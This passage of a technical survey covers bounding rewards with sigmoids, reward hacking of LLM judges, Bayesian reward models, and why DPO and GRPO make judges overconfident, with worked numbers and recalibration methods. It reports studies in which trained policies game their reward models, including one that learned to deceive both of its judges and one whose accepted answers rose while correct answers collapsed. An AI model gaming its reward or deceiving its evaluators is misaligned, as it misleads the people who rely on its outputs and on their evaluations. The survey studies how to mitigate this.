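Limiting the reward helps even without a curve like the sigmoid. Fu and colleagues capped rewards at a fixed ceiling, leaving those below it unchanged, and found that lower ceilings led to less gaming. Min-max scaling is also linear between its limits, and its win rate was within four points of the sigmoid's.

But bounding the reward doesn't help much if the sigmoid is centred in the wrong place. A sigmoid without a reference score has the same bounds as Preference as Reward, yet it did substantially worse than a version with just one reference answer. *SHIFT* (2026), which trains video generators, also found that an uncentred sigmoid pushed most rewards close to 0 or 1, and learning almost stopped. Training on the raw scores and clipping the advantages worked better.

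Fu and colleagues also tested a sigmoid that was three times as steep and shifted three points to the right:

reward = σ( 3 · (centred score − 3) )

At a centred score of 0, the bounding function has a slope of only 0.0004, compared with 0.25 for the ordinary sigmoid, so the policy improved slowly at first. The function is steepest at a score of 3, where the reward model predicts a 95 per cent preference for the new answer. The reward model's predictions were unreliable above about 80 per cent, so the reward rose fastest where the scores were least reliable. The policy began gaming the reward model later in training.

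Clipping also limits the reward but failed completely, probably because its limits follow the running mean of the rewards and so rise as the policy's scores rise. The limits in min-max scaling move too, since they are the lowest and highest rewards seen so far. When training continued for a second epoch, min-max scaling's win rate fell, while the sigmoid's stayed high. That could be because the sigmoid flattens gradually or because its limits never move, and the experiments don't separate the two explanations.

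Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, give a different reason for making the reward curve steep in the middle and flat at the ends. Suppose a developer can give each answer any reward from 0 to B. Making an answer more likely raises the policy's average quality only if that answer is better than the current average. The best reward is therefore B for every answer above the trained policy's average and 0 for every answer below it. Because a tiny change in score near this threshold can flip the reward, they smooth the step into a sigmoid centred there.

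They tested the idea by steering a model's choice of words as it wrote, without training the model. With one steering method, the average score was 3.10 with raw rewards, 2.96 with a simple cap, 3.18 with a sigmoid centred on the base model's average, and 3.37 with one centred on their threshold. The cap did worst because it gave good and excellent answers the same reward. These results support the sigmoid's shape, but the scores came from the same reward model that steered the writing, and the proof assumes that the reward model is right about quality. GPT-4 rated the new method's answers as good as or better than those from raw rewards about 67 per cent of the time, but that figure includes ties, so it is weaker evidence of improvement than it may seem.

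### What changes without a critic

If large rewards do their damage through the critic, the sigmoid should help less in an algorithm that doesn't have one. Fu and colleagues tested this on a second dataset with four base models, using GPT-5-nano to compare the answers. (Two of the authors also judged 200 comparisons involving a sigmoid-trained policy. They put its win rate at 70.0 and 71.5 per cent, close to GPT-5-nano's 68.5.)

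With PPO, the raw reward led to gaming on three of the four models, and the win rate on Gemma2-9B fell to zero. The sigmoid prevented this. It also helped with A2C, another algorithm with a critic, where Gemma2-2B ended with a win rate of about 74 per cent with the sigmoid and 40 per cent without it.

The effect was smaller with GRPO, which has no critic. On Llama-3.1-8B, the win rate with the raw reward fell from 68 to 52 per cent. The policy trained with the sigmoid reward also got worse as its score rose, but ended at 62 per cent. DPO reached about 74 per cent. On Qwen3-4B, the raw reward did slightly better than the sigmoid, with 84 per cent against 81.

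These runs suggest that the sigmoid mostly prevents training from breaking down, which is a separate problem from gaming. In the A2C run on the raw reward, Gemma2-2B's score first rose from 4.5 to 5.5 while its win rate fell, which is gaming. The score then dropped to 1.7. A policy that was successfully gaming the reward model would have kept its high score, so by then training itself had failed.

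GRPO's normalisation also limits what a sigmoid can do. Suppose a good answer has a centred score of 2 and one that exploits a flaw in the judge has a centred score of 8. The table shows how much larger the gamed answer's advantage is than the good answer's.

| Centred scores in the group | Lead of the gamed answer, raw scores | Lead of the gamed answer, after the sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| −2, 2, 2, 8 | 1.68 | 0.34 |
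| 2, 2, 2, 8 | 2.31 | 2.31 |

In the first group, the sigmoid makes the poor answer stand out and leaves little difference between the other three. The second group has no poor answer, so GRPO scales the small remaining gap back to full size and the sigmoid has no effect. As a policy improves, more of its groups will look like the second one, which could explain why some GRPO runs with the sigmoid still showed gaming late in training.

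### The judge's probability as a reward

In an earlier study, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) compared bounded and unbounded rewards in a version of DPO. They trained Llama-3-8B to debate questions about short stories, with two copies of the model defending different answers. The judge, a fine-tuned GPT-4 Turbo, could read only the passages of the story that the debaters quoted, and gave the probability that each side was right.

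Ordinary DPO needs to know only which of two speeches did better. Arnesen and colleagues also used the size of the difference, by giving each pair a target preference:

target = σ( γ · r(first speech) − γ · r(second speech) )

Here r is the reward and γ sets its scale. Training moves DPO's predicted preference, σ(margin), towards this target. If r is the judge's probability and γ is 7, a pair of speeches scored 0.90 and 0.50 has a target of 0.94, while a pair scored 0.99 and 0.90 has a target of only 0.65.

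They compared three rewards: the judge's logit, which is an unbounded score; the judge's probability, which is the sigmoid of the logit; and the logarithm of that probability. The table shows the difference in reward between two speeches, before scaling by γ.

| Judge's probabilities for the two speeches | Difference in probability | Difference in log | Difference in logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 2.20 |
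| 0.99 and 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 2.40 |
| 0.10 and 0.01 | 0.09 | 2.30 | 2.40 |

Using the probability as the reward concentrates training on speeches that settle a doubtful case. Using the logit gives slightly more weight to speeches that make an almost certain judge even more certain. Arnesen and colleagues chose γ so that the total weight on the preferred speeches was the same for all three rewards, so the comparison reflects the shape of the rewards and not their scale.

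All three rewards beat ordinary DPO. Against the debater trained on the probability, the one trained on the logit won 42 per cent of debates and the one trained on the log won 41 per cent. The probability, which is the bounded reward, therefore came first, as it later did for Fu and colleagues, though by a much smaller margin. But the same judge supplied the rewards and decided these debates, so the result shows that training on the probability made the debater more persuasive to that judge, not that it made the debater more honest.

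The same study shows that a bounded reward can still teach a model to exploit the judge. Arnesen and colleagues trained a "consultant", which argued for an assigned answer with no opponent. The judge sided with it 36 per cent of the time before DPO and 50 per cent afterwards, but became no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The consultant's success also carried over less well to another judge, GPT-4o, with a correlation between the two judges' win rates of 0.51 for consultants and 0.98 for debaters. Training with an opponent raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, so the opponent seems to have given more protection than the limit on the reward.

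### A bounded score can still be wrong

If a gamed answer has a centred score of 8 and a good one a score of 2, their rewards after the sigmoid are 0.9997 and 0.881. The gamed answer still gets the higher reward, but the gap shrinks from 6 to 0.12, so a strong enough penalty for leaving the reference model can outweigh it. With the penalty coefficient β at 0.1, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of the gamed answer over the good one by exp(0.12/0.1), or about 3. With β at 0.005, the value Fu and colleagues used, it multiplies them by about 20 billion. At that setting, a policy that perfectly optimised the bounded reward would game the judge unless the reference model almost never wrote such answers. The sigmoid helps in practice because training is steadier and stops long before it reaches that policy.

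Wang, Lin and colleagues prove that the reward limit B also restricts how far the ideal policy can move from the reference model. The ideal policy must do at least as well on the training objective as the reference model, so its divergence penalty can't exceed its gain in reward, which is at most B. Its divergence is therefore at most B/β. With B at 1 and β at 0.005, this bound is 200. That is loose enough to allow a policy that always gives the same answer, even if the reference model would write that answer with a probability of only exp(−200).

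Bounding the reward does rule out one extreme failure. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied reward models that occasionally make enormous errors. If a worthless answer has a reward of 1,000,000, a policy that writes it once in 10,000 attempts gains 100 on average, while the penalty for changing its behaviour may be tiny. If the reward is at most 1, the policy gains at most 0.0001 from that answer. However, Kwa and colleagues found no clear sign of such extreme scores in the two reward models they tested, so this probably isn't the failure that developers usually see. Their proof that optimisation leads to good outcomes also assumes that a judge's errors are independent of an answer's quality, which is unlikely to be true of real judges.

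Bounding the reward isn't enough to stop a model from gaming the judge, as experiments by Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) confirm in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They fine-tuned Qwen3 judges to imitate the scores of a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, on a scale from 0 to 9, then trained three policies with GRPO on the judges' expected scores. Most policies eventually reached the maximum of 9, while gpt-oss-120b's scores for the same answers rose and then fell. A larger judge delayed the decline, but neither that nor a penalty for moving away from the reference model prevented it. Policies trained against the largest judge still learned to exploit its mistakes, even though it had matched gpt-oss-120b closely on ordinary answers, with an agreement of 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

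Liu and colleagues also trained judges that reasoned before scoring. Policies trained with these judges got high scores from gpt-oss-120b, but when the researchers read the answers, they found that the best-scoring policy had learned to deceive both judges instead of helping the user. An independent measure of quality is therefore reliable only if the policy can't fool it in the same way. These two judges were closely related, since one was trained on the other's reasoning.

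The clearest case comes from *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), where the reward was only acceptance or rejection by a fallible checker. GRPO raised the share of accepted answers from 69.5 to 99.4 per cent, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5 to 2.2 per cent. More than half of the accepted answers were already wrong before training, so there were many wrong answers for training to reinforce. But gaming can also begin without many wrong answers already being rewarded. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an optimiser found that a judge gave higher scores for certain keywords, though nothing had directed it to them.

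Another approach leaves the size of the reward unchanged and reduces the influence of doubtful judgments. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives less weight to an answer if a small error in the reward model could turn the answer's advantage from positive to negative. In a toy problem, an ordinary method without a critic settled on the gamed answers, while this weighting suppressed them and achieved the highest true reward.

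### Bayesian reward models

Bayesian reward models estimate a range of plausible rewards for each answer instead of one number. They might reduce gaming, because a policy that exploits a reward model often writes answers unlike those in its training data, where its estimates are least certain. But the developer has to decide how to use the uncertainty. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) shows that the standard Bayesian average makes the problem worse. It replaces the reward with

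effective reward = β · log( average of exp(r/β) )

Suppose β is 1 and an answer's reward is equally likely to be 0 or 2. The average reward is 1, but the effective reward is 1.43 because the exponential gives the optimistic estimate more weight than the pessimistic one. Training would therefore favour this answer over one whose reward is certain to be 1.4.

A developer therefore has to build in caution deliberately. For models that score individual steps of reasoning, *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) combines several predictions and gives more weight to the lower ones. With a centred sigmoid, uncertainty also lowers the reward for answers that seem better than the reference. If the centred score is equally likely to be 0 or 4, the average of the two sigmoids is 0.74, while the sigmoid of the average score is 0.88. For answers that seem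 worse than the reference, uncertainty raises the reward.

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, try to remove the errors in the reward model itself. Their model describes each answer by a set of non-negative features, most of them close to zero, and multiplies these by non-negative weights that all answers share. Training pushes most of the weights towards zero, which should remove features that only happen to go along with good answers. On a test where the worse answers were deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and reward was 0.12 for their model and 0.49 for an ordinary reward model.

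The evidence from training policies is weaker. After PPO with the new reward model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct beat its untrained version in 50 per cent of GPT-4.1's comparisons and lost to it in 22 per cent. Two human experts, who judged 50 pairs, preferred the trained version 51 per cent of the time and the untrained one 31 per cent. These comparisons show that training helped, but they don't show that it helped more than training with another reward model would have.

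The paper compares reward models on eight standard benchmarks, but its averages for the baselines don't match their individual scores. The average recalculated from those scores rose from 67.5 to 75.0 per cent for Llama-3.1, with nearly all the gain coming from one reading test and one trivia test. For a second Llama model, it rose only from 62.1 to 62.3 per cent, while a rival method reached 63.9 per cent. Duan and colleagues didn't compare their model with Preference as Reward. Their reward has no upper limit, so a developer could also centre it and apply a sigmoid to test whether a better reward model still needs a bound.

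## Why are trained judges overconfident?

A judge is overconfident if its confidence in its verdicts is higher than the share that are right. One cause is that a preference pair shows which of two judgments was better but not by how much. DPO with a low β can then turn a modest preference into near-certainty. The evidence that DPO does this to judges is indirect. Researchers have measured overconfidence in prompted judges and in judges trained with reinforcement learning, but the closest experiments on DPO come from translation and forecasting.

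### How large is the gap?

Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested 14 prompted models on the 350 answer pairs in JudgeBench, where one answer is correct and the other is subtly wrong. They measured confidence in up to three ways: the model's stated confidence from 0 to 100, the majority's share of ten sampled verdicts, and the token probabilities of the two verdicts.

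| Judge | Accuracy | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, ten samples | ECE, token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 77–85% | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| GPT-4o | 50–51% | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 42–43% | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

Calibration and accuracy need separate measurements. GPT-4.1, for example, was right about 63 per cent of the time with every readout, but its ECE ranged from 0.26 to 0.35. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) also treats confidence as a different problem from agreement with people or ranking quality.

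The scoring method may exaggerate the gap between confidence and accuracy. Guessing would get 50 per cent of the pairs right, but Mistral-Nemo got only about 20 per cent. Tian and colleagues probably followed JudgeBench's usual rule, which counts a pair as correct only if the judge picks the right answer in both orders. This makes a judge look more overconfident because it compares confidence in one verdict with accuracy on two. Newer judges can also do much better with a fitted readout. In *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, only one of eight was clearly overconfident when compared with human votes.

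*Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) compared judges from the J1 family, which were trained with reinforcement learning to reason before giving a verdict, with their base models. The table shows the stated confidence of the 8-billion-parameter Llama version. The last column adds the ECE to the accuracy, which gives the average confidence if the judge was overconfident across the whole range.

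| Test | Accuracy | ECE | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding problems | 53.7% | 0.300 | 0.84 |
| JudgeBench | 54.9% | 0.263 | 0.81 |
| Human preferences | 60.5% | 0.188 | 0.79 |
| Maths problems | 71.6% | 0.124 | 0.84 |
| RewardBench | 84.4% | 0.007 | 0.85 |

Accuracy varies by 31 points, but the implied confidence hardly changes. This judge looks almost perfectly calibrated on RewardBench only because its accuracy there happens to be close to its usual confidence. A developer who checked calibration on one easy benchmark would therefore learn little about how well calibrated the judge is on hard cases.

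Reinforcement learning had mixed effects on calibration. On JudgeBench, it raised the 8-billion-parameter judge's ECE from 0.188 to 0.263 without changing its accuracy. On questions with known answers, it lowered the 70-billion-parameter judge's ECE from 0.131 to 0.074, and it made little difference to a Qwen judge. When confidence was measured from sampled verdicts, the smaller Llama judge's ECE on human preferences rose from 0.143 to 0.310, because training made its verdicts more consistent but raised its accuracy by only 3 points.

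### What a preference pair leaves out

Suppose 70 per cent of raters would call an answer acceptable, so a calibrated judge should score it 0.7. The judge being trained writes several judgments of the answer, each with a score between 0 and 1. The developer asks one rater to label the answer 1 if it is acceptable and 0 if it is not, then chooses from each pair of judgments the one whose score is closer to the label.

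A score of 1.0 beats a score of 0.7 whenever the rater says yes, which is 70 per cent of the time. But its expected Brier score is worse:

score of 1.0: 0.7 × 0² + 0.3 × 1² = 0.30

score of 0.7: 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21

| Score | Share of pairs won against 0.7 | Expected absolute error | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | – | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 70% | 0.34 | 0.25 |
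| 1.0 | 70% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Ranking the judgments by squared error (the Brier score) or log loss instead of absolute error doesn't help. A score closer to the label has a lower loss under all three, so the pairs are the same. The Brier score rewards honesty through the size of its penalties, which a preference pair discards. For example, a score of 1.0 beats 0.7 by 0.09 if the rater says yes, but loses to it by 0.51 if the rater says no.

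More generally, the higher of two scores wins if the label is above the midpoint between them. A score equal to the median label therefore wins at least half its pairs against any other score, and training pulls the judge towards that median. With yes-or-no labels, the median is 1 if most raters say yes and 0 if most say no, even if the vote is close. A five-point scale is less of a problem if the ratings are roughly symmetrical. For example, if 30 per cent of raters give a 3, 40 per cent a 4 and 30 per cent a 5, the median and the mean are both 4.

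Supervised fine-tuning has the same weakness if the developer selects the training examples by outcome. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024) describes fine-tuning GPT-4 on forecasts that had beaten a human crowd, and warns that this can cause overconfidence. If the crowd correctly gives an event a 70 per cent chance, a forecast of 90 per cent is overconfident but will still beat the crowd's 70 per cent of the time.

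### How DPO amplifies the preference

If a share q of the pairs prefers one output to another, DPO's exact solution for those two outputs is

new odds = reference odds × ( q / (1 − q) )^(1/β)

With q at 0.7 and β at 0.1, the multiplier is (0.7/0.3)¹⁰, or about 4,800. A judge that was equally likely to write 1.0 and 0.7 would now write 0.7 about once in 4,800 attempts.

The effect is more direct in a judge that answers yes or no, because its score is the probability of "yes". The table shows the score it ends up giving if 70 per cent of the labels are "yes".

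| β | Odds multiplied by | Final score if the reference gave 0.5 | Final score if the reference gave 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 5.4 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 0.1 | 4,800 | 0.9998 | 0.9999 |

DPO makes a calibrated judge overconfident even when β is 1, because it multiplies odds that were already correct. Training in rounds would multiply them again each time the latest judge becomes the reference.

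The 70 per cent can still be recovered, because DPO's predicted preference, σ(margin), is exactly 0.7 at this solution. The margin is computed from the trained judge's change relative to the reference judge, while the usual readout uses only the trained judge's token probabilities.

The figure of 4,800 assumes that training reaches the exact optimum, that an independent rater labels each pair, that the two judgments differ only in their scores, and that no third score appears in the pairs. It also assumes that the 70-to-30 split appears in the training data, either in repeated labels for one answer or across answers that the judge can't distinguish. Real training usually stops far short of the optimum. But a training set often contains each pair only once, and a judge that memorises the pairs is effectively trained on a preference of 100 per cent. The loss then keeps falling as the margin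 grows, so there is no finite optimum.

### What the logistic loss guarantees

*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, October 2026) shows that if a predictor can take any value for any pair, it minimises DPO's loss by giving the true log-odds of every preference. This is why σ(margin) is 0.7 in the example.

They also prove that a low loss leads to accurate preference decisions:

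shortfall in accuracy ≤ √( 2 × excess loss )

The excess loss is the amount by which the average loss exceeds its minimum. An excess of 0.01 allows a shortfall of up to 14 percentage points, so the bound is loose. Accuracy here is the share of pairs in which training made the preferred output more likely relative to the other, compared with the reference. Both outputs could still have become less likely, and Wills and colleagues stress that the measure doesn't show that outputs improved. It also doesn't cover the scores a judge writes or its token probabilities.

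A further limit comes from the Bradley-Terry model. DPO gives each output one reward and compares outputs by subtraction, so the differences around any three outputs must add up to zero:

(a − b) + (b − c) + (c − a) = 0

Wills and colleagues measure how far the true log-odds break this rule with triangle-curl, the average square of that sum. It is zero exactly when the Bradley-Terry model holds. Otherwise, if no preference is too close to unanimous and the rewards are bounded, some excess loss remains however large the model is.

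Pairs ranked by a single yes-or-no label do not fit the Bradley-Terry model, in which log-odds add. In the example, with scores of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.5, the higher score wins 70 per cent of the time in all three pairings, a log-odds of 0.85. Under the model, the log-odds of 1.0 beating 0.5 should be the sum of the other two, 1.69, so 1.0 should win 84 per cent of the time instead of 70.

DPO cannot match every preference rate exactly. If the three scores are equally common in the pairs, its best fit predicts that the higher score is preferred 64 per cent of the time for neighbouring scores and 76 per cent of the time for 0.5 and 1.0. At a β of 0.1, the odds of 1.0 over 0.7 then grow by a factor of about 320 instead of 4,800, but the odds of 1.0 over 0.5 grow by a factor of about 100,000. These factors depend on which scores appear in the pairs, but training still pushes the judge hard towards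 1.0.

### What DPO does with near-ties

DPO produced this kind of certainty in a translation experiment. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, sampled 32 English translations of each Chinese sentence and scored them with an automatic quality measure. They paired the best translation with the worst to make a clear pair, and paired the two with the closest scores to make a near-tie. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model either on the clear pairs alone or on both kinds.

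The model trained only on clear pairs tended to give one translation in a new pair a preference probability above 0.8. Even when the two translations were nearly equal, most of its probabilities were close to 0 or 1. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the margin on new pairs, with β at 0.1. A margin of 1.4 corresponds to a probability of 0.8.

| Training | Margin on clear pairs | Margin on near-ties |
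|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 8.2 ± 12.0 | 0.7 ± 13.2 |
| DPO, both kinds | 2.4 ± 3.3 | 0.4 ± 4.8 |
| Rao-Kupper version, both kinds | 2.9 ± 4.3 | 0.0 ± 1.3 |
| Davidson version, both kinds | 4.6 ± 5.8 | 0.0 ± 2.0 |

When the model was trained only on clear pairs, its average margin on near-ties was close to zero, but the margins had a very large spread. The model had no overall bias towards either translation, yet it was almost certain about individual pairs. Adding near-ties to ordinary DPO reduced the spread but also made the translations worse, because the loss still treated one translation in each near-tie as the winner.

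The Rao-Kupper and Davidson versions of DPO replace the Bradley-Terry model with models that allow ties. In the Rao-Kupper version, the probability of a win is σ(margin − log 3), so two equal outputs tie half the time and each wins a quarter of the time. If a near-tie has reached a margin of 4, ordinary DPO pushes the margin slightly higher, with a weight of 0.02, whereas a tie label pushes it back towards zero with a weight of 0.94. Both versions produced translations about as good as those from DPO trained on clear pairs alone.

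These were translations, not judgments, but developers often build judgment pairs in the same way. Trivedi and colleagues used a minimum margin of 2 rating points, which protects against wrong labels but could also leave the judge with no pairs of almost equally good judgments to learn from.

### A test on forecasts

The closest published test of ranking by distance comes from forecasting, where an event's outcome replaces the single rater. In *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025) had two 14-billion-parameter models reason about questions from the prediction market Polymarket and give each event a probability. They collected two different forecasts for each of 9,427 questions, marked the one closer to the outcome as chosen, and trained the models on these pairs using DPO with a β of 0.1. They trained a control model the same way,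 but ordered the pairs at random.

| Result on 2,300 later questions | Phi-4, untrained | Phi-4, trained | DeepSeek-R1 14B, untrained | DeepSeek-R1 14B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average Brier score | 0.221 | 0.200 | 0.212 | 0.197 |
| Forecasts with a Brier score below 0.05 | 21.0% | 35.7% | 23.2% | 32.8% |
| Forecasts with a Brier score above 0.5 | 7.3% | 8.9% | 7.5% | 8.5% |

Both models made many more very good forecasts and slightly more very bad ones. This fits the prediction that ranking by distance pushes forecasts towards 0 and 1. But the average Brier score improved. The randomly ordered pairs explain only part of that improvement for Phi-4 and none of it for DeepSeek-R1.

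The untrained models may simply have been too cautious. If an event has a 95 per cent chance of happening, moving the forecast from 0.7 to 1.0 improves the expected Brier score from 0.11 to 0.05. The same move makes the score worse if the chance is 70 per cent. Training on order alone can therefore help when most cases are clear, even though it makes forecasts worse for the uncertain ones. Turtel and colleagues don't report calibration, so it is unknown whether the trained models became overconfident overall. The Brier score's heavier penalty for large errors, which they say discourages overconfidence, can't have done so here because the training used only the order of the forecasts.

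### Keeping the distances

A developer with several labels for each answer can average them before ranking the judgments. If seven of ten raters say yes, the label is 0.7, and a score of 0.7 ranks above every other score. Averaging helps even with a few raters. A score of 1.0 ranks above 0.7 only if all the raters say yes, which happens in 34 per cent of pairs with three raters drawn at random and 17 per cent with five.

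With only one label per answer, the developer can instead weight each pair by the difference in Brier score. In the example, pairs that favour 1.0 have a weight of 0.09 and pairs that favour 0.7 have a weight of 0.51:

total weight for 1.0: 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.063

total weight for 0.7: 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.153

The weighted majority now prefers 0.7. This works for any two scores because the difference between the totals equals the difference between the expected Brier scores.

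Both repairs are for judges that write a graded score. They don't work if the judge writes only "yes" or "no" and the developer reads the probability of "yes". Averaging makes the overconfidence worse, because "yes" is always closer than "no" to a label of 0.7. Weighting changes nothing, because the two verdicts always differ by 1. Such a judge needs a loss on the probability, such as the squared error of the expected score.

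Reinforcement learning with a proper scoring rule as the reward can also keep the distances, but a detail of GRPO can remove them. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) trained models to predict yes-or-no outcomes that were partly due to chance, using the log-likelihood of the actual outcome as the reward.

| Training | ECE, artificial data | Accuracy, artificial data | ECE, gene-editing experiments | Accuracy, gene-editing experiments |
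|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 75% | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 0.002 | 75% | 0.036 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 75% | 0.038 | 67% |

Accuracy was almost the same in every row, but standard GRPO was badly overconfident. A group of two outputs shows why. Suppose the reward is the Brier score, 70% of raters would label a text 1 and the rest 0, and the two outputs score it 1.0 and 0.7. The score of 1.0 is better by 0.09 when the label is 1 and worse by 0.51 when it is 0. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, so in both cases the better output gets +1 and the worse one −1, as in a preference pair. The score of 1.0 then has an average advantage of 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, and training favours it over 0.7. Without the division, its average advantage is −0.045, and training favours 0.7. Larger groups lose less information,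 but dividing by the standard deviation still gives too little weight to rare, large errors.

*Future-as-Label* (2026) uses the safer form for forecasting, subtracting only the group's mean from a log-score reward. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), two models trained on outcomes reached an ECE of 0.054 and 0.062 on Polymarket questions, close to the market's 0.043. Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, report that proper scores generally improve calibration, but warn that rewarding a single outcome can teach a model to rationalise that outcome in its reasoning. A judge might similarly learn to write rationales that defend one rater's opinion. Proper scoring rules look promising for judges, but these results come from tasks where the outcome eventually becomes known, while a rater's opinion may have no right answer to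 check it against.

### Divided raters

Disagreement between raters also limits how accurate a judge can be. If 70 per cent of people prefer the first answer in every pair, a perfect judge agrees with a random rater 70 per cent of the time, and any confidence above 0.7 is too high. Radharapu and colleagues' results are consistent with this for one family of models. The untrained Qwen judge's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.194 on human preferences and 0.108 on questions with known answers. But for the untrained 70-billion-parameter Llama judge, the figures were 0.121 and 0.131, so divided raters don't always make calibration worse.

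Mistakes in the test labels can make a well-calibrated judge look overconfident. Suppose a judge is right 90 per cent of the time and reports 90 per cent confidence, but one test label in ten is wrong. The judge will agree with 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 per cent of the labels and appear overconfident by 8 percentage points. Developers can tell labelling mistakes from differences in taste by collecting more labels for each pair, since careful raters will agree on the right label in the first case but stay divided in the second.

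Pooling different people's preferences can also produce patterns that the Bradley-Terry model can't represent. Suppose one rater ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, and the best a score-based judge can do is rate all three equally. Wills and colleagues cite other 2026 work that traces part of the error in reward learning to such cycles.

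### Drifting scales and biased comparisons

A judge's scale can also shift between prompts, so that 0.85 means "probably excellent" for an easy question and "possibly wrong" for a hard one. Sood (2026), in *From Scores to Signs*, compared GPT-4.1-nano's scores for 480 chatbot answers with reference scores from GPT-5. GPT-4.1-nano gave 61 per cent of the answers exactly 0.85. It gave 86 per cent of the answers 0.85 or higher, compared with 48 per cent for GPT-5. The average score was 0.84 from GPT-4.1-nano and 0.75 from GPT-5.

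The order of the scores was more useful than their size. Across all pairs where GPT-4.1-nano's scores differed, the better answer got the higher score 73.6 per cent of the time. For answers to the same prompt, the figure was 84.6 per cent, but that comparison has only 26 pairs, and 18 of them included a deliberately unhelpful answer. GPT-4.1-nano got all 18 right and only 4 of the other 8. Easy pairs could therefore explain the whole difference, so it is only weak evidence that the scale drifts between prompts.

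Position and style effects create overconfidence when they change a judge's verdict without lowering its confidence. Suppose a judge is 95 per cent confident in all its verdicts and right in 95 per cent of the cases it decides on quality. If it instead picks whichever answer comes first in one case in five, it is right in only half of those cases and its overall accuracy drops to 86 per cent. Sampling more verdicts in the same order won't reveal the problem, because every sample has the same bias. This may partly explain why ten samples made GPT-4.1 look more certain than its stated confidence did. Averaging the judge's probabilities over both orders moves its confidence in the affected cases back towards 0.5.

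Biases towards length and formatting are harder to correct than position bias, because a developer can't swap these features as easily as the order of the answers. A judge that has learned to favour a style, as Con-J learned to favour long answers from biased training data, will be most confident about answers in that style, and a policy trained on its scores can learn to produce it.

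## Can a judge's scores be recalibrated, and does the correction last?

A developer can correct a trained judge's probabilities by checking some of them against known outcomes and fitting a curve to the results. This takes little computation and often works well on answers similar to those used to fit the curve. The correction is less dependable when the questions become harder or easier, or when a policy trained on the scores starts producing different answers.

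### Fitting a curve

Suppose a judge gives 100 answers a score of 0.9, and 75 of them turn out to be correct. It gives another 100 answers a score of 0.6, and 40 of those are correct. Both scores are too high. Platt scaling, which dates from 1999, corrects them by fitting a slope a and an offset b to the logit of the score:

corrected score = σ( a · logit(score) + b )

The developer normally finds a and b by minimising the log loss over all the labelled answers. With only two distinct scores, the best curve passes exactly through both observed rates, so we can work it out by hand:

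a · logit(0.9) + b = logit(0.75), which is 2.197a + b = 1.099

a · logit(0.6) + b = logit(0.40), which is 0.405a + b = −0.405

Subtracting the second line from the first gives 1.792a = 1.504, so a is 0.84 and b is −0.75. A new answer with a score of 0.8 then gets a recalibrated score of σ(0.84 × 1.386 − 0.75), or 0.60.

Temperature scaling is simpler because it divides the logit by one fitted number, the temperature, and has no offset. On the same 200 answers the best temperature is about 2.3, which turns 0.9 into 0.72 and 0.6 into 0.54. The 0.54 is still much too high, because temperature scaling can't move a score across 0.5. Temperature scaling suits a judge that is equally overconfident in both directions, such as a pairwise judge with no bias towards either position.

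Beta calibration has three fitted numbers:

corrected score = σ( a · log(score) + b · log(1 − score) + c )

If b equals −a, this is Platt scaling. Otherwise, the curve can adjust high and low scores differently. With a at 1, b at −0.5 and c at 0, a score of 0.99 falls to 0.91 while a score of 0.01 stays at 0.01. That would help with a judge that is too confident when it approves an answer but not when it rejects one.

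Isotonic regression finds the step function that best fits the labels without ever decreasing, and it doesn't assume a formula. Suppose five answers have scores of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and only the second, fourth and fifth are correct. The third answer scores higher than the second but is incorrect, so the method averages their labels, and the corrected scores are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. Any future answer with a score of 0.8 or more would get a probability of 1 based on only two labels. This overfitting is why isotonic regression needs far more labels than the other methods.

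If their slopes have the usual signs, these curves never reverse the order of two scores, so they help only when the size of a score matters.

### How many labels does it take?

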